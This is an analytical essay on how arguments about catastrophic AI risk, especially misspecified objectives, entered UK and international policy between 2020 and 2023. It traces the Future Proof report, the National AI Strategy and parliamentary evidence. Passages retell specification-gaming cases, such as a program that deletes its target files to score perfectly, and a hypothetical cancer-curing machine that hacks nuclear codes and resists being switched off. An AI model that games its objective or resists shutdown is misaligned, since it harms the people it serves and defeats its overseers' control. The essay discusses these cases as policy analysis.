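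Cave also described a survey by his centre and the BBC in which about a quarter of roughly 1,000 people explained AI as robots or something similar. He complained that most of the mainstream media still illustrated the subject with pictures of the Terminator. A witness who then warned about machines escaping human control might have seemed to encourage the confusion Cave wanted to correct.

### From evidence to recommendations

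The committee concluded that the government's approach to risk was too secretive, too short-term and too focused on separate events. Several of its proposals resembled Ord's, but it drew on other witnesses in the relevant passages.

| Ord's proposal | Committee's proposal | Witnesses the committee drew on |
|---|---|---|
| A Chief Risk Officer and an Office for Risk Management | A Government Chief Risk Officer and an Office for Preparedness and Resilience | Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet minister; the statistician David Spiegelhalter; others |
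| Rate the country's vulnerability to a risk as well as its likelihood | Plot risks by impact and vulnerability as well as by impact and likelihood | Kristen MacAskill and Jim Hall, who study infrastructure; others |
| Give more weight to the distant future in Treasury appraisals | Stop Treasury practices that discourage long-term spending on risk | Letwin; Lord Ricketts, a former National Security Adviser |

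The shared job title seems to be the best evidence of Ord's influence, since he used it early enough for the committee to borrow, but many companies have chief risk officers and the two jobs were different. Ord's officer would oversee departments while a separate institute audited them. The committee's officer would lead an independent body that both set standards and carried out the audits. Letwin had argued for an independent body because he thought a minister for resilience would never persuade the Treasury to spend money on something that was not happening. Ord may have helped make the idea familiar, but the committee could have reached the same recommendation without him.

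AI fared worse than institutional reform in the House of Lords report. The committee had chosen AI as a subject for its early sessions, alongside biosecurity and infrastructure, but the report has no box on it, while it has boxes on climate change, space weather, biological attack, Covid-19, an Icelandic volcano and a damaged reservoir. Its summary warns about people using new technologies maliciously, which is a different problem from a machine pursuing a badly chosen goal. In the chapter on resilience, the committee noted that all four witnesses from the January session wanted international efforts to tackle "the risks posed by AI", but did not say there what those risks were.

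The committee's main recommendation also suited other dangers better than AI. It wanted the government to spend less effort predicting individual disasters and more on "generalised resilience", the ability to withstand and recover from whatever happened. That makes sense for floods, power cuts and most pandemics, because the same supplies, volunteers and communications help in many emergencies. But nobody can recover from an existential catastrophe, so a country has to prevent it. The committee partly allowed for this by asking officials to keep a short list of very severe risks that needed special planning. It also asked them to assess risks over five years instead of two, and over 15 years for the most serious or least likely ones. On Ord's figures, and again assuming the risk is spread evenly over time, the chance of a catastrophe from AI over 15 years would be about 1 in 60, which would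 be much harder to leave off the list.

The UK government published its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* on 17 March 2022. The response answered the committee's recommendations and described improvements already under way, so a reform that matched the committee's advice may have begun before the committee gave it. The Lords did not debate the report until 12 January 2023, six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, by which time peers no longer needed a book or a committee witness to make them think of AI.

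## The Future Proof report, June 2021

While the Lords committee was still taking evidence, Ord was working on a second set of proposals for the same government. In *Future Proof*, Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021) advised ministers on preparing for extreme risks and costed many of their proposals so that the Treasury could consider them in its next spending review. They concentrated on biological threats and AI because they thought policy-makers already gave much more attention to climate change and nuclear weapons. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, launched the report on 2 June 2021.

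Angus Mercer, CLTR's chief executive, had been a policy adviser in the international development secretary's office. Sophie Dannreuther, its director, had been a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office. Ord's name came first on the cover page, and the introduction gives his estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe, citing *The Precipice*. But three other people wrote the section on AI: Jess Whittlestone of CSER; Jade Leung, who worked on governance and policy at OpenAI and sat on CLTR's board; and Markus Anderljung of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI lists the section among its own research as *Futureproof*.

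CSER's publication page lists eleven authors for *Future Proof*. Five had posts or affiliations at CSER, five worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Leung was at OpenAI. Ord's book gave them a well-known number and a lead author whom officials might recognise, though they did not need it to learn that AI might be dangerous.

CLTR, formerly called Alpenglow, wanted to make the world more resilient to extreme risks by working with governments, academics, other think tanks and risk specialists in business. Much of its money came from donors with the same concerns. By June 2022 it had received more than $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $100,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. Effective altruism, a movement Ord helped to found, tries to work out how to do the most good. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's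 *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $885,000 for Alpenglow from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of CSER. The Future of Life Institute's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* records a recommended grant of $769,000. In August 2024 Open Philanthropy, a much larger donor, recommended £4 million over three years and offered to match other donations, according to its *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*.

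A minister would have been mistaken to treat *Future Proof* as an independent check on Ord's ideas. None of this funding makes the proposals wrong, however, and the 2024 grant came too late to have paid for the report.

### How much of the argument was left

Whittlestone, Leung and Anderljung opened with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016. They wrote that AI did not need to improve further to pose extreme risks, and sorted those risks into three groups. Misuse means using AI unethically, for instance by faking videos to disrupt politics. Accidents happen when systems behave in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misinterprets its surroundings and crashes. Structural risks come from AI changing society, perhaps by causing sudden unemployment or concentrating power in a few companies and states.

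*Future Proof* adapted this scheme from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), which it cited in a footnote. The definition of accidents and the example of the car are almost word for word the same in both. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had also thanked Leung for her help. The close match is good evidence that Oxford's AI governance researchers influenced the report. The scheme cannot have come from Russell's *Human Compatible*, which was published eight months after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article.

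Zwetsloot and Dafoe had used the structural idea to explain accidents as well as social change. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian it had detected early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors and felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive. The case is useful to set against LeCun's assurance that designers would add safeguards, since Uber's engineers had one and disabled it. *Future Proof* left the case out and described structural risks as likely to appear in the longer term.

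A misspecified objective would have to count as an accident, since nobody intends the result, but it differs greatly from the car crash. A more capable car would fail at its task less often and so crash less, whereas a recommender system that harms people by maximising clicks is succeeding at its task and may do more harm as it becomes more capable. An official who learned about accidents from the car example could reasonably conclude that more capable AI would prevent them. HSToday, a homeland security news site, carried a similar complaint that discussion of accidents and misuse gives too little prominence to whether a machine's decisions match human goals, although developers can specify its objectives wrongly and the machine can learn them wrongly.

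Researchers who worry about existential risk disagree about the word "accident" too. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter took the author to mean that a catastrophe might result from negligence, which is neither deliberate misuse nor an innocent accident. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. So calling something an accident need not excuse anyone, but it might still lead an official to choose the wrong remedy.

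Future Proof discusses AI with human-level intelligence only after the three groups. It cites a survey that gave 2040 as the median date for such AI and adds that there is no reason AI would stop at that level. A single sentence then predicts great benefits and warns that a human-level AI "not aligned with human objectives and values" would also be an extreme risk. Apart from a similar sentence in the summary, the report says nothing more about this problem, which Russell and Ord considered the most serious.

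The AI section of *Future Proof* gives the conclusion of the argument without the reasoning. It does not explain how a machine might become unaligned, why greater ability would make this worse, or why people could not just switch the machine off. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* covers all three points in a few lines.

Some of the reasoning appears 22 pages later, in a section on research funding written by Haydn Belfield of CSER. Belfield wrote that a very capable system pursuing "an incorrectly specified goal" could take harmful actions, and asked how to design objectives and training that would teach AI systems what people want. In this short version of the misspecification argument, Belfield identified the wrong goal as the cause and implied that the danger depends on the machine's ability, but left out why the machine would resist correction. Belfield listed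 robustness as a separate problem, partly because a system might learn the wrong objective even if its designers had chosen the right one.

*Future Proof* has no example like the bank account in Ord's evidence to the Lords, and it does not mention Russell, King Midas or recommender systems. It also omits Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 risk from AI, so readers who saw his 1 in 6 estimate of the total risk could not tell that AI accounted for more than half of it.

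### Where the date of 2040 came from

The AI section attributes the date to "hundreds of scientists" but gives no source. The date matches a result in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to answer a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They asked for the years by which there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for 50 per cent and 2075 for 90 per cent.

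| Group | Replies | People invited | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 88 | 2048 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 | 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 | 100 | 2050 |
| All | 170 | 549 | 2040 |

The AGI conferences supplied 42 per cent of the replies, mostly from people committed to building AGI, and every other group gave a later date. Seven respondents said the chance would never reach 50 per cent, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the calculation. "Scientists" was also a loose description. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* points out that the first group seems to have contained many philosophers.

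The survey had already reached a wide audience through the blog Wait But Why, in a passage that the advertising agency Ogilvy reposted. The blog described a question put to "hundreds of AI experts", which is close to the wording in *Future Proof*, but anyone summarising the survey might have chosen similar words.

In 2016, machine-learning researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2058. A newer survey, conducted in 2019, was available by 2021. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports no significant change in researchers' answers to a similar question. By October 2023, the date had moved forward to 2047 in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, according to AIMultiple.

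The 2040 date was a defensible guess, but the AI section relied on it heavily. Officials assessed risks over a two-year horizon, and *Future Proof* gave them little other evidence that human-level AI deserved attention soon. A sceptical official who checked the source would have found an eight-year-old questionnaire that most invitees had not answered.

### Which recommendations needed the argument

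The first five recommendations below come from the AI section and the other two from Belfield's section on research.

| Recommendation | Annual cost | Does the case for it depend on misspecified objectives? |
|---|---|---|
| Track progress in AI research | £600,000 | No |
| Bring technical experts into government | £1.5 million | No |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command | None given | No |
| Stress-test computer and AI systems throughout their lifetimes | £200,000 | Partly |
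| Change the official definition of lethal autonomous weapons | None given | No |
| Provide computing power for research | £35 million | Partly |
| Fund more AI safety research | None given | Yes, for alignment |

The government would develop ways to measure what AI systems could do and how they affected society. It could build on the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *CDEI AI Barometer* (2020), which covered the use of AI and data in five sectors in Britain. The misspecification argument gives a specific reason to measure a system's ability, because that ability determines how much damage a wrong objective can do. But Whittlestone and her co-authors warned only that Britain might fall behind and react too late, which could be true of any fast-moving technology.

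Future Proof proposed recruiting experts through a scheme like TechCongress, an American programme that places technologists in Congress. Some would work in Parliament and others in the civil service, while existing officials could apply for training in AI, as they already could for economics. Ministers could have approved this proposal and the one on tracking without believing that AGI was possible. Together, the two would cost £2.1 million, slightly less than the £2.19 million that Ord had proposed in January for much the same work.

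Future Proof asked the Ministry of Defence to commit to keeping AI out of nuclear command and control systems, and to seek an international agreement. It cited the history of near misses and the risk of an accidental launch. A warning system could misread its sensors and cause a launch even if its designers had given it the right objective. The report also called on Britain to promise not to carry out cyber operations against other countries' nuclear command systems, a pledge that concerns people's behaviour rather than the objectives of machines.

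Stress-testing is more closely related to misspecification. Future Proof recommended that specialists look for flaws during development, training and early use, then at regular intervals until a system was retired. A wrong objective that is harmless in a weak system can become dangerous in a more capable replacement, so a single test could miss it. But the proposal concentrated on accidents and on weaknesses that an attacker might exploit. A tester who tried to break into a recommender system could correctly report that it was secure even though it was still maximising clicks. The budget of £200,000 a year would also have paid for very few testers.

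Future Proof criticised the Ministry of Defence for defining autonomous weapons too narrowly. Under the ministry's definition, an autonomous system had to understand "higher-level intent and direction", choose a course of action without depending on human oversight, and act to bring about a desired state. It argued that this required almost human-level intelligence, so no weapon in development would meet the definition and Britain would struggle to discuss real ones with other governments.

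Future Proof could have added that the ministry's definition of autonomy excludes the weapons that the misspecification argument gives reason to worry about. A machine that understood its commander's intent and acted on it would avoid the King Midas problem. A drone that attacked everything matching a description, without understanding why its commander had chosen it, would still have that problem, but the ministry would not have called the drone autonomous.

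Belfield's fund for computing power would have cost about 15 times as much as all the priced proposals in the AI section combined. Many recent advances had depended on computing budgets that universities could not afford, and he thought this was pushing research towards short-term aims. Researchers could have used the fund for alignment, but also for medicine, energy, open-source models and audits of commercial systems. Startups Magazine covered a separate report that proposed something similar for purely economic reasons, a pool of cloud-computing credits to help the British AI sector.

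Research on giving machines the right objectives, part of the call for more safety research, was the only item that would make little sense without the misspecification argument. Belfield suggested three bodies that could distribute the money but did not say how much they should have. The report reserved no money for alignment in its priced proposals, which total £53.4 million a year plus a one-off £3 million prize for technology to identify unknown pathogens.

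### The launch

The most complete public explanation of the danger came from a journalist, Chivers (2021), in an article for UnHerd. He retold several stories from a 2018 paper about programs that evolve by copying the most successful versions of themselves with small random changes. In one, simulated creatures had to travel from one point to another as quickly as possible. The programmers hoped they would learn to slither or hop, but the creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over in the right direction. Another program had to produce text files as similar as possible to a set of target files. It earned a perfect score by deleting the targets and producing blank files.

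These examples had an advantage over Midas and the cancer machine because they had happened. They show that even a machine too simple to understand what its designers meant can satisfy an instruction in ways they did not foresee. They don't show that a far more capable machine, carefully tested by its designers, would still make the same mistakes. Chivers moved from these toy systems to catastrophe by imagining much more powerful systems with much greater responsibilities. His example was a machine that gets rid of cancer by hacking nuclear codes and killing everyone, and resists being switched off. He admitted that this was perhaps unrealistic.

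UnHerd's readers therefore learned more about misspecified objectives than officials could from the AI section of *Future Proof*. Chivers already knew the argument because he had written a book partly about existential risk. He called the report's AI proposals "relatively commonsense" and especially liked the one on nuclear command. But the machine in his example hacks the weapons of former Soviet states, which a British promise about British weapons would not prevent.

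Chivers also wrote that AI researchers saw about a one in six chance of existential catastrophe once human-level AI arrived. This appears to be the 18 per cent average in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where the most-cited authors gave 8 per cent. Ord's one in six is a different estimate, which covers all causes over a century, so a writer who uses the figure did not necessarily get it from Ord.

Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* used Ord's figure, with the comparison to Russian roulette, and recommended the report to leaders around the world. It called superintelligence an existential risk without explaining why, then moved on to cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. It presented the chief risk officer as the report's most important proposal.

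The report's authors and their colleagues adjusted the message to the occasion. On launch day, Belfield and Tildy Stokes, a consultant to CLTR, published *Boosting R&D spending on extreme risks will make Britain safer*. It defined alignment clearly but did not explain what might happen if alignment researchers failed. It began with the Oxford vaccine and presented safety research partly as a way for Britain to compete as a "science superpower".

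Ord and Dannreuther wrote even less about AI in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Extreme risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*. They gave the 1 in 6 figure and compared their proposals to an insurance policy. They listed AI as a threat alongside climate change and nuclear war, but their three priorities were preventing another pandemic, improving how the government managed risk, and leading other countries to do the same.

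The front of *Future Proof* carries endorsements from four peers, one serving MP, the former minister Oliver Letwin and a former American defence official. Lord Browne and Lord Rees were members of the Lords committee on risk, and Letwin was one of its witnesses, so the same small group was hearing, giving and endorsing similar advice. None of the seven mentioned AI. Wera Hobhouse, the MP, praised the recommendations as insurance against "some of the biggest threats we face", which doesn't show whether she had a view on AI.

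### Speaking to officials in their own terms

This approach suited ministers, who understood after Covid-19 why they should prepare for disasters but had no similar experience of a machine escaping control. Future Proof gave them costs, responsible departments and traffic-light ratings of how much attention each problem was getting, with the government's focus on AI rated amber. Officials could support better monitoring or more technical staff without having to decide whether Russell was right, and the money would not be wasted if he was wrong. A report that opened with machines resisting their off switches might have reminded them of the Terminator and quickly lost their interest.

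American policy researchers made a similar choice. A month after *Future Proof*, Arnold and Toner (2021) warned in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that fragile AI could fail in cars, power plants, hospitals and weapons. Policy-makers already had experience regulating safety in all of these.

But calling the problem an accident changes what a government should do about it. The government's review of defence and foreign policy had promised a centre to speed up the adoption of AI. If the main danger is that machines misunderstand their surroundings, adopting more capable ones should reduce it. But adopting more capable machines could increase the danger if it comes from people giving them the wrong objectives, and the government would then have a reason to slow down or set conditions first. The recommendations in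 the AI section don't mention that reason.

*Future Proof* could have explained the problem of specifying an AI system's goals without frightening anyone. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* describes specification as conveying to a machine-learning system exactly what its designers want. This is fairly easy when the system has to pick out pictures that contain a traffic light, and much harder when people cannot put their intentions into precise mathematical language. An official can follow that without believing in superintelligence, and the report could then have explained why the problem gets worse as systems become more capable. Belfield's few lines on incorrectly specified goals would have been a good start if they had been in the AI section.

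The omission mattered more because the government was preparing its AI strategy, and Ord and Dannreuther wanted extreme risks to have a firm place in it. Civil servants drafting the strategy who read only the AI section would have found a warning about unaligned AI and a date for its arrival, but no explanation of why anyone would build it by mistake.

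## What entered government documents, September 2021 to January 2023

On 22 September 2021, sixteen weeks after the launch of *Future Proof*, the UK government published its *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan to make the country an "AI superpower". Near the end, the government wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", but it did not explain what would make such a machine non-aligned. The next sentence was about dangers already present, such as deepfakes, misinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on critical infrastructure.

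The UK government's *National AI Strategy* discusses AGI in a passage headed "The longer term". The government acknowledged that AGI might seem like science fiction, but wrote that concern about AI safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". It planned to focus first on existing AI, while also watching how the technology developed, taking the possibility of AGI seriously and steering AI in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction". The endnotes to this passage cite a 2016 article from *Technology Review*, Russell's *Human Compatible*, and a report on the ethics of AI from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The citation of Russell's book is the firmest known link between any of the three books and British AI policy before the 2023 surge.

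Dafoe and Russell wrote *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* in response to Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had asked colleagues when superintelligence would arrive. About two-thirds of them expected it to take more than 25 years, and Etzioni concluded that few saw AI as a threat. Dafoe and Russell replied that he had never asked them about a threat. Bostrom had asked researchers about this, and more than half of the highly cited ones who answered saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity. The article's last paragraph summarised most of the misspecification argument by tracing the danger to "deploying an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives".

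The strategy cited *Human Compatible* as a whole, with no page number, to support a claim about who held the concern. For that purpose, Russell's standing as a textbook author was more useful than his reasoning. A civil servant who read only the strategy would have learned that serious people were worried, but would have had to follow the endnote to the book to learn why.

Further down the same page they wrote that AI could change the world as much as the car or the internet had, "long before any system 'wakes up'". Even in quotation marks, the phrase reintroduces the conscious machine that Dafoe and Russell had dismissed in the article the drafters cited. To show how useful AI had become, the drafters also listed media recommendation systems among its everyday uses, between spam filters and navigation apps. These systems were Russell's main example of a wrong objective doing harm.

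### The strategy beside Future Proof

The later passage on AI risk has no endnotes, so any debt to *Future Proof* has to show in its content and wording.

| Subject | *Future Proof*, June 2021 | Strategy's passage on AI risk, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in AI | Measure it and its effects on society, for £600,000 a year | Take "a more precise and timely approach" to monitoring it |
| Technical expertise | Recruit experts through a scheme like TechCongress, for £1.5 million a year | Evaluate the expertise the government has |
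| Research infrastructure | Provide free computing power, for £35 million a year | Evaluate its value |
| Safety research | Invest more in it | Expect the national research programme's "emphasis on AI theory" to support safety |
| Nuclear weapons | Keep AI out of command and control | Leave the Ministry of Defence to explain how it will develop and use AI |
| Testing | Stress-test systems throughout their lifetimes | No proposal |
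| Human-level AI | An extreme risk if not aligned with human objectives and values | A long-term risk if "non-aligned" |

The first three subjects appear within two consecutive sentences of the strategy, probably not by chance. The strategy also refers to "extreme risks that could be made real with AGI", using the term that Ord and his colleagues had been urging the government to adopt all year. They had asked for posts and money, but the government promised to coordinate, evaluate and monitor. The strategy addressed the request for more alignment research only with a remark about AI theory.

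The matching proposals also predated *Future Proof*. Ord had put all three to the House of Lords in January. In notes written in 2019 and published in 2022 as *A policy professional's perspective on preventing TAI risks*, a British policy specialist had already urged the government to hire and keep more people with technical backgrounds, arrange secondments from universities and fund safety research. (TAI stands for transformative AI, which could rapidly and radically change human welfare or power.) The overlap is therefore better evidence that a circle of researchers and campaigners had reached the drafters than that the drafters worked from one report.

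Nothing in the strategy's passage on AI risk matches *Future Proof* as closely as documents with a direct shared source can match each other. In *Future Proof*, Ord and his co-authors wrote that existential risks "do not allow for meaningful recovery" and are by definition unprecedented in human history. Nearly the same sentence appears in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, which the Cambridge researchers had sent to the Lords.

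The government planned to set up "horizon scanning" within six months to make officials more aware of AI safety, and scheduled work on catastrophic risks for 12 months and beyond, which gives some idea of how urgent it thought each was. The aim of the work on catastrophic risks differed between two parts of the strategy. In the list of actions at the end, officials would learn how to "anticipate and prevent" catastrophic risks. In the summary at the front, they would learn what the public sector could do to "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks", which involves promoting the technology as well as guarding against it.

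In 2019 the policy specialist had doubted whether a government should recognise the risk from advanced AI while experts disagreed so much about it. By 2022 the specialist thought explicit recognition was unnecessary, provided that the rules for existing AI would still work if extreme risks appeared later. By that standard, the sentence about AGI mattered less than the white paper on regulation that the government had promised for early 2022.

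### Who could have put AGI in the strategy

On 7 February 2022 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) released a joint paper by Ord, Angus Mercer and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran CSER. They welcomed the strategy's sentence on AGI as the first of its kind from the government and took no credit for it. CLTR's supporters, however, have cited the strategy as proof that *Future Proof* influenced policy at the highest levels. The three also asked ministers to improve their tracking of AI progress and bring in more technical experts. These were the first two requests on AI in *Future Proof*, which suggests they thought the strategy had left both unfinished.

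In the strategy, the government thanked its AI Council, an independent committee of experts, for a "central role in gathering evidence", along with survey respondents and other people it did not name. The council's *AI Roadmap*, published in January 2021, drew on more than 100 outside experts and called for a national strategy. Ministers referred to the roadmap the next month in the *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

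Yet none of the Roadmap's 16 recommendations mentions AGI or alignment. The Council came closest when it suggested a "moonshot", an ambitious and risky research project, to develop methods for safe, ethical, explainable and reproducible AI. It wanted these methods in order to speed up the use of AI across many sectors. The Roadmap explains why Britain had an AI strategy in 2021, but not why the strategy included the sentence about AGI. Members of the Council could still have raised the subject in conversation, and its head, Tabitha Goldstaub, had endorsed Russell's book.

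Ideas about AI risk could also have reached the strategy through DeepMind. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis, who had set out to build AGI, became an adviser in 2018 to the Office for AI, which published the strategy. The strategy has a separate box on DeepMind's work on proteins. Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser until November 2020, had blogged about the dangers of advanced AI before he entered government. Ord had also advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office.

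The best evidence for the Oxford route is a remark by Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience quoted in the joint paper. When the government asked for views on its planned resilience strategy in July 2021, Mordaunt said ministers needed to follow the work of "the Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity" on humanity's prospects against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters. She plainly meant the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked. So at least one minister knew of the institute's interest in AI two months before the National AI Strategy appeared.

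The citations therefore point to Russell's influence, while the similar recommendations, the ministerial mention and a record of advising the government point to Ord's. None of this evidence shows who wrote the sentence. Hassabis was advising the Office for AI, so officials could have written something like it even if neither book had existed. *Human Compatible* made the sentence easier to defend. Russell's Reith Lectures played no part, because the BBC did not broadcast the first until 1 December 2021.

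### Johnson borrows an image

The prime minister acknowledged Ord more publicly on the day the strategy came out. In *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, Johnson (2021) began with the fossil record, telling delegates that the average mammal species lasts about a million years and that humanity has been around for about 200,000. If a million years is a human lifetime of 80, he said, humanity is now 16, old enough to know roughly how to drive and how to unlock the drinks cabinet. He quoted Ord's line that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble".

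In *The Precipice*, Ord uses the comparison to describe a species whose power has grown faster than its wisdom, and he applies it to all the dangers people have created. Johnson applied it to climate change. The COP26 conference in Glasgow was 40 days away, and he wanted countries to make commitments on "coal, cars, cash and trees". He mentioned AI once, with robotics, as a way to produce more food.

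Johnson had taken the image from a book in which Ord rated AI a hundred times more likely than climate change to cause an existential catastrophe. It was not improper to use it for climate change, which can do enormous harm without ending humanity's prospects. But the image of the adolescent is easy to use without Ord's argument about AI. A reckless teenager knows what he wants and ignores the consequences, whereas the designers in Russell's examples may be careful people who have left something out.

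Johnson said people go on wrecking their habitats because they have got away with it so far and so expect to again. That line would have suited AI better, since the company in the clicks example makes the same mistake when it upgrades its machine. Johnson's remedy was more technology, and he told delegates they had "nothing to fear and everything to gain" from a green industrial revolution. If Russell is right, following the same advice with AI could make matters worse.

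Johnson knew about fears of AI before Ord's book came out. In September 2019 he asked the same assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots to look after the old or "pink-eyed terminators" to cull the human race. Two years later he quoted Ord accurately but left out AI. A named author and an exact quotation are about as strong as evidence of influence gets, but here they show Ord's influence on a speech about climate rather than AI.

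### The United Nations

Ord's work had appeared in a UN report before Johnson quoted him at the UN. In December 2020 the UN Development Programme published his short essay on existential risks, under his own name, in its *Human Development Report*, which was mainly about the pressure people put on the planet. The essay's inclusion shows that the report's editors wanted readers to hear from him, but it does not mean the UN adopted his views.

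UN Secretary-General António Guterres used similar language in *Our Common Agenda*, published twelve days before Johnson spoke. He called for an effort to define the "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks" facing humanity, and proposed a report on global risks every five years and an emergency platform for responding to major shocks. Bostrom had introduced the term "existential risk" to academic debate in 2002, so the phrase alone doesn't show that Guterres drew on Ord, but the earlier essay makes it likely that some UN staff knew Ord's version of the concept.

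Guterres suggested that a global agreement on digital technology could promote regulation to keep AI aligned with shared global values. He used the same verb as alignment researchers, but for the task of deciding what societies should permit. Even if governments agreed on their values and wrote them into law, engineers might still have no reliable way to build those values into a machine.

In a joint paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer proposed that Britain work with countries such as Australia, Japan and New Zealand on simple arrangements for handling extreme risks. These might lead to a treaty backed by UN Security Council resolutions. They wanted Britain to improve its own system first, because other countries would have little reason to take advice from a government that had not followed it.

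### What became of the wording in 2022

The Ministry of Defence was the first department to return to the subject, in its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of June 2022. *Future Proof* had recommended that the ministry keep AI out of nuclear command systems altogether. The ministry instead promised that people would keep political control of nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but allows one that warns a prime minister of an attack. A warning system trained to miss as few attacks as possible, with no penalty for false alarms, could score perfectly by reporting an attack every time. If a prime minister believed one of those false alarms, the ministry would still be keeping its promise, because a person would still have political control.

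The ministry moved closer to the position of *Future Proof* on autonomous weapons. *Future Proof* had criticised the ministry's old definition as too narrow. In a policy statement released with the strategy, the ministry called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a description that covers weapons engineers know how to build. Other governments and campaign groups had been asking for something similar for years, so the change is weak evidence that Ord and his co-authors influenced the ministry.

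The white paper on regulation did not appear in early 2022. In July the government published a shorter policy paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, in which ministers described AI by its adaptiveness and autonomy and proposed six principles for existing regulators to apply. None of the six addressed long-term risk. Ministers also told regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than "hypothetical or low risks". A regulator could easily have classed AGI as hypothetical, although the government had promised ten months earlier to take it seriously.

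One of the principles was that AI should be technically secure and function as designed. This addresses failures such as a self-driving car mistaking a lorry for the sky, but not misspecified objectives, because a recommender system that maximises clicks is functioning as designed. Caroline Gorski of Rolls-Royce had made much the same point to the House of Lords 18 months earlier. Another principle required people to use AI safely, but each regulator was left to decide what this meant in its own sector, and no regulator was responsible for machines that might work in every sector.

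The government had also promised in the AI strategy that its resilience strategy would review the approach to emerging technologies. The *UK Government Resilience Framework*, which the Cabinet Office published in December 2022, concentrated on systems that help with any emergency, and these could not replace a plan for AI. It announced a Head of Resilience and an annual statement to Parliament. Ord and the Lords committee had both wanted a chief risk officer. The new post loosely resembled that role, but it sat inside the Cabinet Office and lacked the independence the committee had asked for.

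### Washington and Brussels

In the United States, Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022, and Congress passed it in December as part of the annual defence bill. It required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess catastrophic risks and plan for them. These included pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change, and deliberate and accidental threats from emerging technologies. The list closely resembles Ord's table, but researchers had been compiling such lists since long before 2020, and the Act mentions neither Ord nor Russell. Congress defined existential risk more narrowly than Ord, as the potential for human extinction. A machine that took control of the world and kept people alive would not meet that definition, though it could still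 count as a global catastrophe.

Russell had a closer connection with the campaign over the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, of April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, so a system without one could escape the strictest rules. The Future of Life Institute, which Russell advised, lobbied to close this gap, and in December 2022 EU governments agreed to seek some duties for "general purpose AI". Russell uses almost the same phrase for AGI, but the legislators meant existing software that other companies could adapt to many uses. The campaigners' main practical argument was that a small firm building a product on someone else's large model cannot inspect or repair the model, so its original developer should share the responsibility. That is a good reason to regulate such models even if they all have the right objective.

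### Two witnesses from Oxford

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records the first public session of its inquiry into AI governance, held on 25 January, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. Greg Clark, the chair, began by reading out three questions that ChatGPT had written for the committee in two seconds, which bore "a very uncanny resemblance" to the ones the committee meant to ask. The clerks thought ChatGPT had probably had access to the inquiry's terms of reference. The MPs would soon hear a version of Russell's argument, but they were already interested in AI without prompting from him or Ord.

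The first two witnesses were Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student there. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked about bias. Osborne said that a machine trained on biased data will reproduce the bias, but that perfect data would not solve the problem, because AI meets "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want". He told a story from Paris in 1908 about a dog that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. The dog then started pushing children into the river so that it could rescue them, and soon it was pulling them out every other day.

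This is an easily understood example of a misspecified objective. The people of Paris wanted children to be safe but rewarded the dog for rescuing them, and a less resourceful dog would have done no harm. Butler said she was very worried about AI "for that reason", and then asked how to stop people putting all their confidence in it. Her next question was about a Black man who had spent a week in an American jail, accused of a robbery in a place he had never visited. Like many readers of Christian's book, she was concerned about an injustice that was already happening.

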